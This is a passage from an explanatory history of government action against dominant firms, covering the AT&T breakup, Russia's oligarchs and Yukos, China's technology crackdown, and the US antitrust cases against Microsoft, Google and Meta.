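Over five years, citations increased by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Citations by young and small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, while those by large, established companies rose by about 6 percent. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said the suit had allowed independent semiconductor companies "to really get started".

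The study found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the suit was about. Manufacturers could now use Bell's inventions, but their main potential customers were Bell companies, which bought from Western Electric. In other industries, the decree both made AT&T's patents free and kept AT&T from competing, so the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

### Rivals with a political voice

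In 1968 the FCC ruled in its Carterfone decision that customers could connect other companies' equipment to AT&T's network. AT&T then required that equipment to connect through a protective device, which AT&T supplied. Rival manufacturers complained of delays, and the government later showed that AT&T did not require the device for its own identical equipment. The network kept working normally when the FCC replaced the devices with a certification system.

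In 1969 the FCC let a small company, MCI, sell private lines between offices in St. Louis and Chicago. MCI soon began offering ordinary long-distance calls as well. The FCC tried to stop it, but a federal appeals court ruled in MCI's favour in 1977.

AT&T called it "creamskimming" when rivals served only the most profitable routes. Suppose a call costs 20 cents to carry on a busy route and 60 cents on a quiet one, and AT&T charges 40 cents for both. A rival that serves only the busy route can charge 30 cents and still make a profit. AT&T then has to charge more on the quiet route or lose money. It also used long-distance profits to keep local rates low, so it warned that competition would raise local telephone bills.

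AT&T was right about the subsidies, but MCI's calls had to go through AT&T's local exchanges at both ends. AT&T could therefore decide how well MCI's service worked and how much it cost to provide.

MCI sued AT&T for damages in 1974 and pressed the Justice Department to act, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. AT&T asked Congress to pass a bill restoring its monopoly, but its competitors now had lobbyists too, and the bill failed.

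### Greene's court and Baxter's theory

The Justice Department filed a new suit in November 1974, asking the court to take both Western Electric and the local companies away from AT&T. The attorney general, William Saxbe, wanted to restore confidence in his department after the Watergate scandal. Legal disputes delayed the case until 1978, when Judge Greene took it over. He made the two sides agree on whatever facts they could, and the trial began in January 1981.

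Ronald Reagan became president five days later. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed the suit, and the Defense Department argued in a paper that a breakup would endanger military communications. A cabinet task force recommended dropping the case. But the decision fell to William Baxter, a law professor who now ran the Antitrust Division. Baxter said he would "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*. The new attorney general backed him, mainly out of resentment at other departments' interference.

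Baxter accepted large companies in general, but he objected to one company owning both a regulated monopoly and competitive businesses, since it could charge the competitive businesses' costs to the monopoly's customers. Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 and spends half the year on local exchanges and half on office equipment. If the company tells regulators that 80 percent of the work was on exchanges, telephone subscribers pay $80,000, and the office equipment seems to cost $30,000 less than it did. Regulators would have to check thousands of such claims. Baxter wanted to remove the incentive by putting local service in separate companies.

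In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, writing that the evidence so far showed AT&T had broken the law "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". The two sides settled on 8 January 1982, before AT&T had finished its defence.

| | Decree of 1956 | Decree of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Local companies | AT&T kept them | AT&T gave them up |
| Western Electric and Bell Laboratories | AT&T kept them | AT&T kept them |
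| Other businesses | Closed to AT&T | Open, except electronic publishing over its own lines for seven years |
| Patents | Free licences for existing patents | No duty to license |
| Review in court | One brief hearing | Months of review and over 600 public comments |

The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. They could not offer long-distance service between regions or make equipment. Greene approved the settlement in August, after changing it to let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages directories. On 1 January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional companies, soon nicknamed the Baby Bells. AT&T's stockholders received shares in all seven.

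### Why the result differed from 1956

Defense officials supported AT&T in both antitrust cases. Attorney General Herbert Brownell already wanted to end the first case in the 1950s, but William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division in 1981, wanted to win the second. The settlement also partly met the military's objection by requiring the regional companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, so the government could break up the company and still keep the service it depended on.

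The FCC had also changed its position. In the 1950s it told the Justice Department that AT&T did not need to give up Western Electric. By the early 1970s it said it could not effectively regulate Western's prices. And in 1949 there was no long-distance competitor like MCI to complain about AT&T.

The Tunney Act of 1974 also made a private deal harder by requiring a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement was in the public interest. The two sides tried to avoid this review by filing their settlement in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree. Greene called their argument "disingenuous" at best and held the review anyway.

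AT&T had several reasons to settle. Its executives expected Greene to rule against them, and they most feared losing Western Electric. A judgment would also have helped competitors who were suing for damages, whereas AT&T admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. MCI had already won $1.8 billion from a jury, though the courts later reduced this sharply. A House bill would also have put stricter limits on the company. AT&T wanted to sell computers, and the settlement released it from the 1956 ban.

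The settlement took away AT&T's local exchanges, the main source of its power over competitors. But most newspapers called it a victory for the company, which had kept its most profitable businesses and given up its least profitable.

### Prices and invention

Interstate long-distance prices fell by roughly a third between 1984 and 1990, while local rates rose. Long-distance prices fell partly because of competition and partly because the FCC cut the fees that long-distance carriers paid to local companies. The FCC instead put a monthly charge on each telephone line, which for households rose from $1 in 1985 to $3.50 in 1989. People who made many long-distance calls gained, while those who made few often paid more. According to the Federal Judicial Center, customers were also less satisfied with their service in the years after the breakup.

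The evidence on invention is more favourable. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) finds that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent after the breakup. Companies unconnected with Bell produced the increase. Bell's successors patented less but made as many top inventions as before. The breakup may not explain the whole increase, because the FCC had begun opening the market in 1968. Still, free access to Bell's patents alone had produced no increase in this industry after 1956. Equipment makers also needed customers that AT&T did not own, and the breakup provided them by making seven large regional telephone companies independent.

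Even so, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023), the researchers' summary of the study, does not recommend breakups as a general remedy. It warns that the costs can be enormous and advises governments to look first for a cheaper way to get the same benefits.

### The local companies buy AT&T

AT&T had misjudged which businesses to keep. It lost heavily on computers and left that business in 1996, when it also spun off Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories as Lucent. Competition steadily reduced its long-distance profits, while the regional companies prospered from local service and the fees they charged long-distance carriers.

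In 1996 Congress replaced the decree's restrictions with a new law, and the regional companies began buying one another. Bell Atlantic merged with the New York and New England company and then with GTE, a large independent telephone company, to form Verizon, which later bought MCI. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought the regional companies in California and the Midwest. In 2005 it bought AT&T for $16 billion and took the AT&T name, and the next year it bought BellSouth. Six of the seven regional companies had merged into two. But they competed with cable and mobile companies as well as each other, and neither controlled the whole national network as the Bell System had.

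## Russia's oligarchs and China's technology companies, 1995–2026

The Russian and Chinese governments acted against some of their countries' richest businessmen much faster than the US Justice Department, which spent seven years in court before AT&T agreed to be broken up. They could act quickly because their leaders also controlled the police, the courts and most of the media. In Russia, a few of these businessmen, known as oligarchs, had earlier gained considerable power over the state.

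### Loans for shares

In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin's government badly needed money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies but had raised only $36 million by September, and parliament had banned sales of oil company shares. A banker, Vladimir Potanin, suggested a way round the ban. Businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government had not repaid them by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. They lent about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies, according to Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010). The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

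Mikhail Khodorkovsky's Bank Menatep gained control of the oil company Yukos through a loan to the state. In December 1995 Menatep's side lent $159 million against 45 percent of the shares. A year later it sold them to a related company for about $160.1 million, a profit of $1.1 million. The lender kept 30 percent of the profit, about $0.3 million, so the state received $159.8 million in all. That was 45 percent less than the $290.5 million the shares were worth at October 1995 stock market prices. The true discount was probably larger, because a buyer normally pays extra for control. An affiliate of Menatep won 78 percent of Yukos in December 1995, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note*.

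The bidders often worked together. In the auction for Sibneft, another oil company, a bid of $100.3 million beat one of $100.1 million. Menatep, on the losing side, had guaranteed the winning bid, and one of the winners had guaranteed Menatep's. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* complained that the organisers rejected a rival bid on a technicality.

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks critics exaggerate the harm. Other emerging markets sold state shares at an average discount of about 34 percent, and the Russian buyers risked losing everything if the Communists won the 1996 election. The largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who bought shares in their own companies. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 percent at the oil companies sold to oligarchs and by 15 percent at state-owned ones. These figures are a good defence of how the oligarchs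 ran the companies, but not of the auctions. Treisman also reports that disqualified bidders more than once tore open their envelopes to reveal far higher offers.

### An election and two television channels

The lenders could auction the shares only after the presidential election of summer 1996, so they needed Yeltsin to beat the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov. They helped pay for a campaign that spent far more than the legal limit of about $3 million. Treisman cites a journalist's finding that they still made a net profit, through special deals in government bonds.

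Television probably mattered more than the money. Vladimir Gusinsky got nothing from the auctions but still used his channel, NTV, to support Yeltsin. Boris Berezovsky, who got a share of Sibneft, effectively controlled ORT, the largest channel, although the state owned 51 percent of it. Yeltsin began the year far behind but won the election in July. He then made Potanin a deputy prime minister and gave Berezovsky a post on the Security Council.

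Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman puts the revenues of their main industrial companies at about 6 percent of national output, and thinks 15 percent is the most anyone could claim. The bankers' political power came from television, loans and access to a sick president, and a new president could take all three away.

### Putin's terms

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. That July he met 21 leading businessmen at the Kremlin and, by most accounts, offered to leave their privatized companies alone if they stayed out of politics. Nobody published the terms, so in practice Putin decided who had broken them.

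Putin had already begun to assert control over television. NTV had reported critically on the war in Chechnya and mocked him in a puppet show. In June 2000 prosecutors had its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, arrested on fraud charges and jailed him for three days. In July he agreed to sell his media group to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. The press minister signed an annex to the contract promising that the charges would be dropped, and prosecutors dropped them. Gusinsky left Russia and disowned the deal, but Gazprom, also a major creditor of the group, took control of NTV in April 2001. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities had used Gusinsky's detention to make him sell.

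Berezovsky's channel, ORT, attacked Putin for responding slowly when the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000. Berezovsky went abroad that autumn as prosecutors pursued him and sold his ORT shares to Roman Abramovich, a business partner who had stayed on good terms with the Kremlin.

### The destruction of Yukos

Khodorkovsky stayed in Russia and became more ambitious. Guriev and Rachinsky, in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, put his fortune at $24.4 billion, about twice Abramovich's. He paid for two liberal parties and some Communist candidates, and members of parliament friendly to Yukos opposed higher oil taxes. He wanted to build a private pipeline to China, although a state company owned Russia's main pipelines. In February 2003 he told Putin on television about corruption among officials. Later that year he agreed to merge Yukos with Sibneft and discussed selling a large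 stake to ExxonMobil or Chevron. His plans threatened the Kremlin's control of parliament, oil exports and the ownership of oil companies.

Police arrested Khodorkovsky's associate Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky in October. According to the English High Court's judgment in *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026), both men received nine-year prison sentences in May 2005 and later received further sentences on new charges. Putin pardoned Khodorkovsky in December 2013.

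The tax claims began in December 2003. Yukos had sold its oil cheaply to trading companies registered in regions with tax breaks. These companies resold it at the market price, so most of the profit arose in those regions. The tax ministry said the trading companies were shams and billed Yukos as if it had made the sales itself. With penalties, the demands for 2000 to 2004 came to more than $24 billion.

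*European Court of Human Rights finds for Yukos Oil Company* (2011), published by Monckton Chambers, the London barristers' chambers of the company's counsel, describes how the authorities collected the tax. They froze all of Yukos's assets as soon as they made the first assessment, emptied its bank accounts, forbade it to use its assets to pay the tax, and then fined it for not paying.

On 19 December 2004 the government auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which produced most of Yukos's oil. The only bidder was Baikal Finance Group, a company about two weeks old and unknown in the industry. It paid $9.37 billion, about half of Dresdner Bank's and JP Morgan's valuations, according to International Arbitration Attorney, a legal website. Within days the state oil company Rosneft bought Baikal. A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006, and Rosneft and Gazprom acquired nearly everything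 that was left. The authorities struck Yukos off the company register in November 2007.

### Tax evasion or expropriation?

Yukos did evade some tax. In 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague, hearing a claim by its majority shareholders, found fraud in two low-tax districts, Lesnoy and Trekhgorny, and false declarations under a tax treaty with Cyprus. But they found no evidence of fraud in Mordovia, the region Yukos had used most.

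After the Russian government sent Yukos its tax bills, it stopped the company from selling assets to pay them, then sold the most valuable asset for half price. These actions made the tax harder to collect, and they are the best evidence that the government wanted more than the money. Sibneft had used similar tax schemes, but its main owner, Roman Abramovich, stayed out of opposition politics, and in 2005 Gazprom paid about $13 billion for control of the company.

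The arbitrators called the measures expropriation under the guise of taxation and wrote that Russian courts had "bent to the will of Russian executive authorities to bankrupt Yukos". IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* reports that they estimated the shareholders' loss at $66.7 billion and deducted 25 percent for the tax frauds, which left $50 billion. They valued the loss as of June 2014 rather than the date of the Yuganskneftegaz auction, when it would have been $22 billion, because they held that victims of an unlawful expropriation may choose the later date.

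The European Court of Human Rights had been more cautious. In *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), it found that Russia had violated the company's rights, but not that Russia had discriminated against Yukos or acted from an improper motive. As the court later restated the violations, Yukos had too little time to prepare its defence, some of the penalties were unlawful and the authorities enforced the debt too harshly. European Sources Online's *European court faults Russia over Yukos* reports that both sides claimed to have won.

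The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the human rights judges wanted direct proof of a hidden motive, which governments seldom leave, while the arbitrators drew their conclusion from the whole pattern of events. In 2014 the human rights court awarded the shareholders a further €1.9 billion, but in 2017 Russia's constitutional court ruled that the government did not have to pay.

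### Trying to collect

Khodorkovsky and his partners had held their Yukos shares through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which let the shareholders take their claim outside Russia. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal against the arbitration award, which the court said brought "a definitive end" to the dispute (AP, 2025). With interest, Russia then owed an estimated total of more than $65 billion (OSW, *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'*, 2025). In March 2026 the High Court in London held that the shareholders were entitled to judgment for the full damages (Transnational Dispute Management, *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation*, 2026). Russia appealed, and the Court of Appeal made it put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Law360, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award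 Suit*).

The shareholders now need to find Russian property that a court will let them take. Two of them are asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, according to Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). Euroclear holds most of the Russian central bank money that the European Union froze in 2022. Kommersant's *Суд ЕС запретил бывшим акционерам ЮКОСа вступить в спор ЦБ РФ* (2026) reports that an EU court has refused to let them join the central bank's case about the freeze.

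They also compete with other creditors. In Finland, Yukos Capital, a former financing arm of the company, is claiming €4.3 billion under a separate award. It is one of three claims against Russia and Gazprom that total more than €25 billion, and the claimants will probably not recover most of it because Russia has too little property in Finland, according to Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026).

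Since invading Ukraine in 2022, the Russian government has taken over many more companies. In 2023 it put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under temporary state management. Prosecutors have also sued Russian owners, often arguing that a privatization in the 1990s was unlawful or that the owner lives abroad. In 2025 a court gave Moscow's Domodedovo airport to the state. Staying out of politics no longer protects businessmen much, despite the assurance Putin reportedly gave them in 2000.

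### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Hundreds of millions of people relied on Chinese technology companies for shopping, payments and loans. The companies never chose a president or owned the television news, but by 2020 the Communist Party saw their influence as a problem.

Ant Group, a finance company founded by Jack Ma, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a first share sale. On 24 October Ma told bankers and officials that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that outdated regulation was holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

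The regulators had a serious concern that Ant would lose little if borrowers did not repay. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but carried only about 2 percent of them on its own books. On a loan of 1,000 yuan, it collected a fee and risked about 20 yuan of its own money, while banks and other investors risked the other 980. Draft rules published on 2 November would have made online lenders put up at least 30 percent of loans they made jointly with banks, or 300 yuan in this example. But the securities regulator already knew how Ant made its loans when it approved the listing two weeks earlier, so the speech probably explains the timing.

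In December 2020 the antitrust regulator began investigating Alibaba, the online marketplace that Ma had also founded. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for punishing merchants who also sold on rival sites. Alibaba thanked the regulator and did not appeal. The case took less than four months, compared with nearly five years for the American case over Google's search monopoly.

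Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator had advised it to wait. Two days later the regulator announced an investigation into Didi's handling of data, and it soon ordered app stores to remove the company's app. Didi delisted from New York in June 2022, after its shares had lost more than 80 percent of their value. The next month the regulator fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

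### One percent

The Chinese state has also gained influence by buying very small shareholdings with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. An ordinary investor with 1 percent could not appoint a director. A state fund later took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A government that can withdraw a company's licence needs far fewer shares to control it than the zaibatsu families, who needed about half the shares of a holding company.

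In January 2023 Ant changed its voting arrangements, which cut Ma's share of the votes from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. He had largely disappeared from public view and lived abroad for a time, but he kept his shares and was not imprisoned, by contrast with Khodorkovsky, who lost his company and spent ten years in prison.

### What the crackdown cost

Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, and China's large technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Venture capital investment in China also fell steeply after 2021. The crackdown was only one of the causes, since China also had long pandemic lockdowns and a property slump, and American investors faced new restrictions and rising interest rates at home. Nobody has convincingly separated these effects.

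Chinese leaders evidently thought the campaign was too damaging. From 2022 they promised to support technology companies, and in early 2023 a senior official said the campaign was basically complete. In February 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party leader, held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma. A Private Economy Promotion Law followed that year. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the law reaffirmed the importance of private firms. It argues that Beijing can compel its AI companies to cooperate, but that doing so might drive away the researchers who make those companies useful.

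### Who gained

The owners lost power in both countries, but the public gained more protection in China than in Russia. Chinese merchants could sell on several sites with less fear of punishment, and stricter lending rules made it harder for Ant to leave banks with loan losses. But the internet regulator that punished Didi for misusing passengers' data also oversees censorship, and the public has little protection against the state's use of such data.

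Russians gained much less. The oligarchs had used television for their own ends, but NTV had also reported independently on the war in Chechnya. After 2001 no national channel regularly challenged Putin. The state gained Yukos's oil, but the arbitrators doubted that this served the public interest, which they distinguished from Rosneft's. The state also broke up a company that, Treisman reports, had invested $1.1 billion in oil exploration and production in the first ten months of 2003, substantially more than any other Russian oil company.

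Neither the Russian nor the Chinese government had to persuade an independent judge, face a hostile parliament or let an owner argue his case on national television. That is why Alibaba accepted its fine without an appeal and Gusinsky agreed to sell within weeks of his arrest. But the lack of such checks also makes a government's later promises hard to believe. China promised in a 2025 law to protect private property, but the courts that apply the law answer to the Communist Party.

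## Microsoft, Google and Meta in the antitrust courts, 1998–2026

The American government's antitrust cases against Microsoft, Google and Meta moved far more slowly than China's case against Alibaba. Each took between three and a half and five years to reach a remedy or a verdict. The government sought a breakup in all four cases, two of which were against Google. Only the judge in the Microsoft case ordered a breakup, in June 2000, and an appeals court overturned his order a year later.

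### Why a browser threatened Windows

In the late 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. It owed much of this dominance to network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. For operating systems, the effect works through other companies' programs. People want the system with the most programs, and developers write for the system with the most users. Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge who tried the Microsoft case, called this the "applications barrier to entry". Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, but got only about 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market before it gave up.

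Suppose a program costs $5 million to adapt to another operating system, one user in ten buys it, and each sale brings in $10. The developer would take in $100 million on a system with 100 million users, but only $2 million on one with 2 million users, a loss of $3 million. The smaller system needs 5 million users for the developer to break even, but most people won't switch to it until it has the programs they want.

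Netscape's Navigator, a web browser released in 1994, offered a way round this barrier. Programs get basic services, such as drawing a window on the screen, through application programming interfaces, or APIs. Navigator had some APIs, and it ran on Windows, Apple's computers and several other systems. A program written for Navigator could therefore run on all of them, including the system with 2 million users, without anyone spending the $5 million. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned his staff in May 1995 that Netscape could "commoditize the underlying operating system". Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, threatened Windows in the same way, and Netscape distributed it with Navigator.

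Navigator never had enough APIs to support something like a word processor, so the government was accusing Microsoft of destroying a threat before it had become a competitor. Nobody could prove what Navigator would have grown into, and this later became the main obstacle to a breakup.

### The trial and the breakup order

Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and forbade computer makers to remove it from Windows. It mixed the browser's code into Windows 98. It gave AOL and other internet providers a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted Explorer and limited their use of Netscape Navigator, and it threatened to cancel the Macintosh version of Office unless Apple favoured Explorer. Navigator had about 80 percent of browser use in early 1996, but by 2002 Explorer had more than 90 percent.

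The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998. Jackson published his findings of fact in November 1999, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. He found that Microsoft had monopoly power and had used it to keep Navigator and Java from weakening the applications barrier. In April 2000 he ruled that the company had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolize browsers and tied its browser to Windows.

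On 7 June he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with Office, Internet Explorer and almost everything else. They could not rejoin for ten years. Gates and any other insider with more than 5 percent of Microsoft could keep shares in only one of the new companies, whereas Rockefeller had received shares in all the pieces of Standard Oil.

The two companies would not have competed with each other at first, since one would have dominated operating systems and the other office software. The plaintiffs expected the applications company to sell Office for rival systems such as Linux, because it would no longer have a reason to protect Windows. Those systems would then have the programs that most businesses needed. The plan was a clever answer to the applications barrier, but Jackson adopted it without hearing evidence on whether it would work.

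### The appeal and the settlement

In a unanimous ruling on 28 June 2001, seven appeals judges upheld the most important finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, though they rejected some of the acts Jackson had counted against it. They reversed the ruling on browsers because the government had never properly defined a browser market, and sent the tying claim back for a new trial under a more lenient test.

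The appeals court also threw out the breakup. It said Jackson should have held a hearing on the remedy and explained his choice better. It wanted stronger proof that Microsoft owed its monopoly to its illegal acts before any judge split the company. Jackson had also given secret interviews to reporters during the case, and told one that Gates had a Napoleonic idea of himself. The court found no actual bias, but it removed him from the case because the interviews made him look biased.

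By then George W. Bush was president. In September 2001 his Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek to break up Microsoft, and on 2 November it settled. The change of administration made this easier, but the appeals court had already made a breakup much harder to win, and a Democratic administration might well have dropped the demand too.

Under the settlement, computer makers could install rival browsers and hide Microsoft's. Microsoft had to disclose the APIs that its browser and similar products used and let other companies' servers communicate properly with Windows. Nine states and the District of Columbia refused to sign and asked for tougher terms. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, rejected most of their requests and approved the settlement in November 2002.

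### Did the case make room for Google?

Google became a company six weeks before the Microsoft trial opened. Within a few years most of its users reached it through Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or made Google work badly. Many supporters of antitrust think Microsoft held back because of the case. Gates said in 2019 that the suit had distracted Microsoft and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Google's Android, though blaming the suit was also a convenient way to explain why Microsoft lost the phone market.

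Others argue that new technology weakened Microsoft without the courts' help. Windows kept more than 90 percent of the market for years after the settlement, and Navigator never recovered. Microsoft lost its hold over computing mainly because people started using websites and phones, which did not depend on Windows and which the settlement hardly affected.

There is some direct evidence that the settlement restrained Microsoft. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista made it hard to use rival programs for searching a computer's own files. Microsoft agreed to change Vista, although it denied that the settlement required this. But Google was already one of the world's most valuable companies, so the change cannot explain its rise.

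Microsoft's internal records from 1998 to 2005 would be better evidence, because they could show whether managers proposed to block Google and lawyers stopped them. Economists could also test whether start-ups and investment grew faster after 2001 in the fields closest to Windows than in other software, much as Watzinger and colleagues did with Bell's patents.

From 2010 Microsoft had to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, which Americans did not get. It then left the screen off about 15 million computers for over a year, and the European Commission fined it €561 million. Comparing browser use in Europe and America, and on computers with and without the screen, would show the screen's effect, but not how fear of prosecutors had affected Microsoft ten years earlier.

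### Google search

The government's search case against Google, filed in October 2020, closely followed the reasoning of the Microsoft judgment. Google had built the best search engine, but it then paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make that engine the default on their browsers and phones. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), these payments came to more than $26 billion a year and closed about half the search market to rivals.

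Search also has network effects. A search engine improves by using data on what people type and which results they choose, so the engine with the most users improves fastest. It then attracts more users and advertising, and can pay more to be the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used its contracts to maintain this cycle and keep its rivals from benefiting from it.

Mehta set out the remedy in September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He refused the government's request to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, mainly because the appeals court in the Microsoft case had required a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal acts and the monopoly. Google's contracts had helped it, but so had its better product. Chrome accounted for 20 percent of American searches, and the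 government's economist estimated that a sale would move only about 7 percent of the market to rivals. Mehta also wrote that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", noting that more than 80 percent of Chrome's users lived outside the United States and that the browser relied on Google's computers and engineers for everything from security to automatic updates.

No witness at the first trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedy hearing did. Mehta widened the remedy in response, banning exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as for search, and letting AI companies that planned to compete in search apply for Google's data. But he also treated AI as a reason for restraint, which Vaheesan (2026) criticizes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute,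 which filed briefs supporting the government.

Mehta's own findings only modestly supported the hope that AI would restore competition. Microsoft's Bing had added AI without gaining market share, and Google's AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. But while Google dominated search, it was far behind in chatbots, which might replace search. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app 140 million.

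The main dispute on appeal is over payments. Mehta banned exclusive deals but still let Google pay to be the default, because banning the payments could badly hurt the companies that received them. The government says allowing them leaves the problem in place. If Google earns 5 cents from a search and a rival earns 3, Google can offer a phone maker 3.1 cents and still keep 1.9. The rival cannot match that even by giving up all its revenue, so the phone maker will choose Google even without an exclusive contract.

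Google appealed in January 2026, and the government and the states followed in February. The government no longer seeks a sale of Chrome, only a ban on the payments. The appeals are still undecided. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December.

### Google's advertising technology

When someone opens a news site, a program called an ad server chooses which ads to show. It collects bids from exchanges, where advertisers compete for the space. Google owned both the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. The Justice Department and eight states sued Google in January 2023. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally required publishers to use DFP to get full access to AdX.

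The government asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and possibly DFP. She refused on 2 September 2026 and issued her full opinion two weeks later. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists her reasons, including the difficulty of the work involved and the lack of a committed buyer. Possible buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal in any large purchase. Brinkema also thought AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising, although AI had affected it less than it had affected search.

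Google must instead send AdX's bids to rival ad servers in real time and connect both products to Prebid, a free system that many publishers use. Its AdWords buying tool must not favour its own exchange. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and rightly pointed out that Google had offered many of the concessions only under pressure from the trial, but the government had argued throughout that such rules would not be enough.

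ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Google's owner, Alphabet, had gained $1.3 trillion in market value since the search remedy. Enthusiasm for AI explains much of this, but investors evidently did not expect the courts to do Google serious harm. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that by October Google was using its appeal in the advertising case as grounds for delaying the trial of a separate case brought by publishers.

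### Meta and the vanishing market

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the FTC had allowed. The FTC argued that Facebook had bought the two companies because it feared they would become competitors.

To prove that Meta had a monopoly, the FTC had to define a market. It chose "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. Meta dominated that market, which included Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but excluded TikTok and YouTube.

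By the time of the trial in 2025, Americans were spending only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm as on TikTok. When a technical failure or a government ban made one of these apps unavailable, many of its users moved to the others.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, whether or not it had one in the past, and that including TikTok in the market was enough to defeat the claim. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

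Boasberg's description of the market in 2025 is convincing, but his rule gives companies a reason to delay. A company could buy its most dangerous competitor, profit from the purchase for ten years and escape a breakup because a new competitor had arrived. The FTC was partly responsible for the outcome in Meta's case, since it waited eight years after the Instagram purchase to sue.

### Court calendars and product cycles

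| Case | Complaint | Remedy or verdict | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | Internet Explorer took nearly the whole browser market |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | ChatGPT appeared and passed 100 million daily users |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | AI answers began to draw readers away from websites that carry advertisements |
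| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | Facebook and Instagram filled up with short videos |

These dates leave out appeals, which also affect what judges are willing to order. Brinkema said during the hearings that conduct rules could take effect during an appeal but a sale probably could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. The slowness of the courts therefore became an argument for conduct rules, the milder remedy.

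Judges have also been reluctant to redesign products. The appeal court in the Microsoft case agreed that mixing the browser's code into Windows was illegal, but the final settlement let Microsoft leave the code there and only hide the browser. Mehta refused to make Google offer a choice of search engines on its products, partly because, under precedent, courts should avoid dictating design. He wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte" and that judges should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility".

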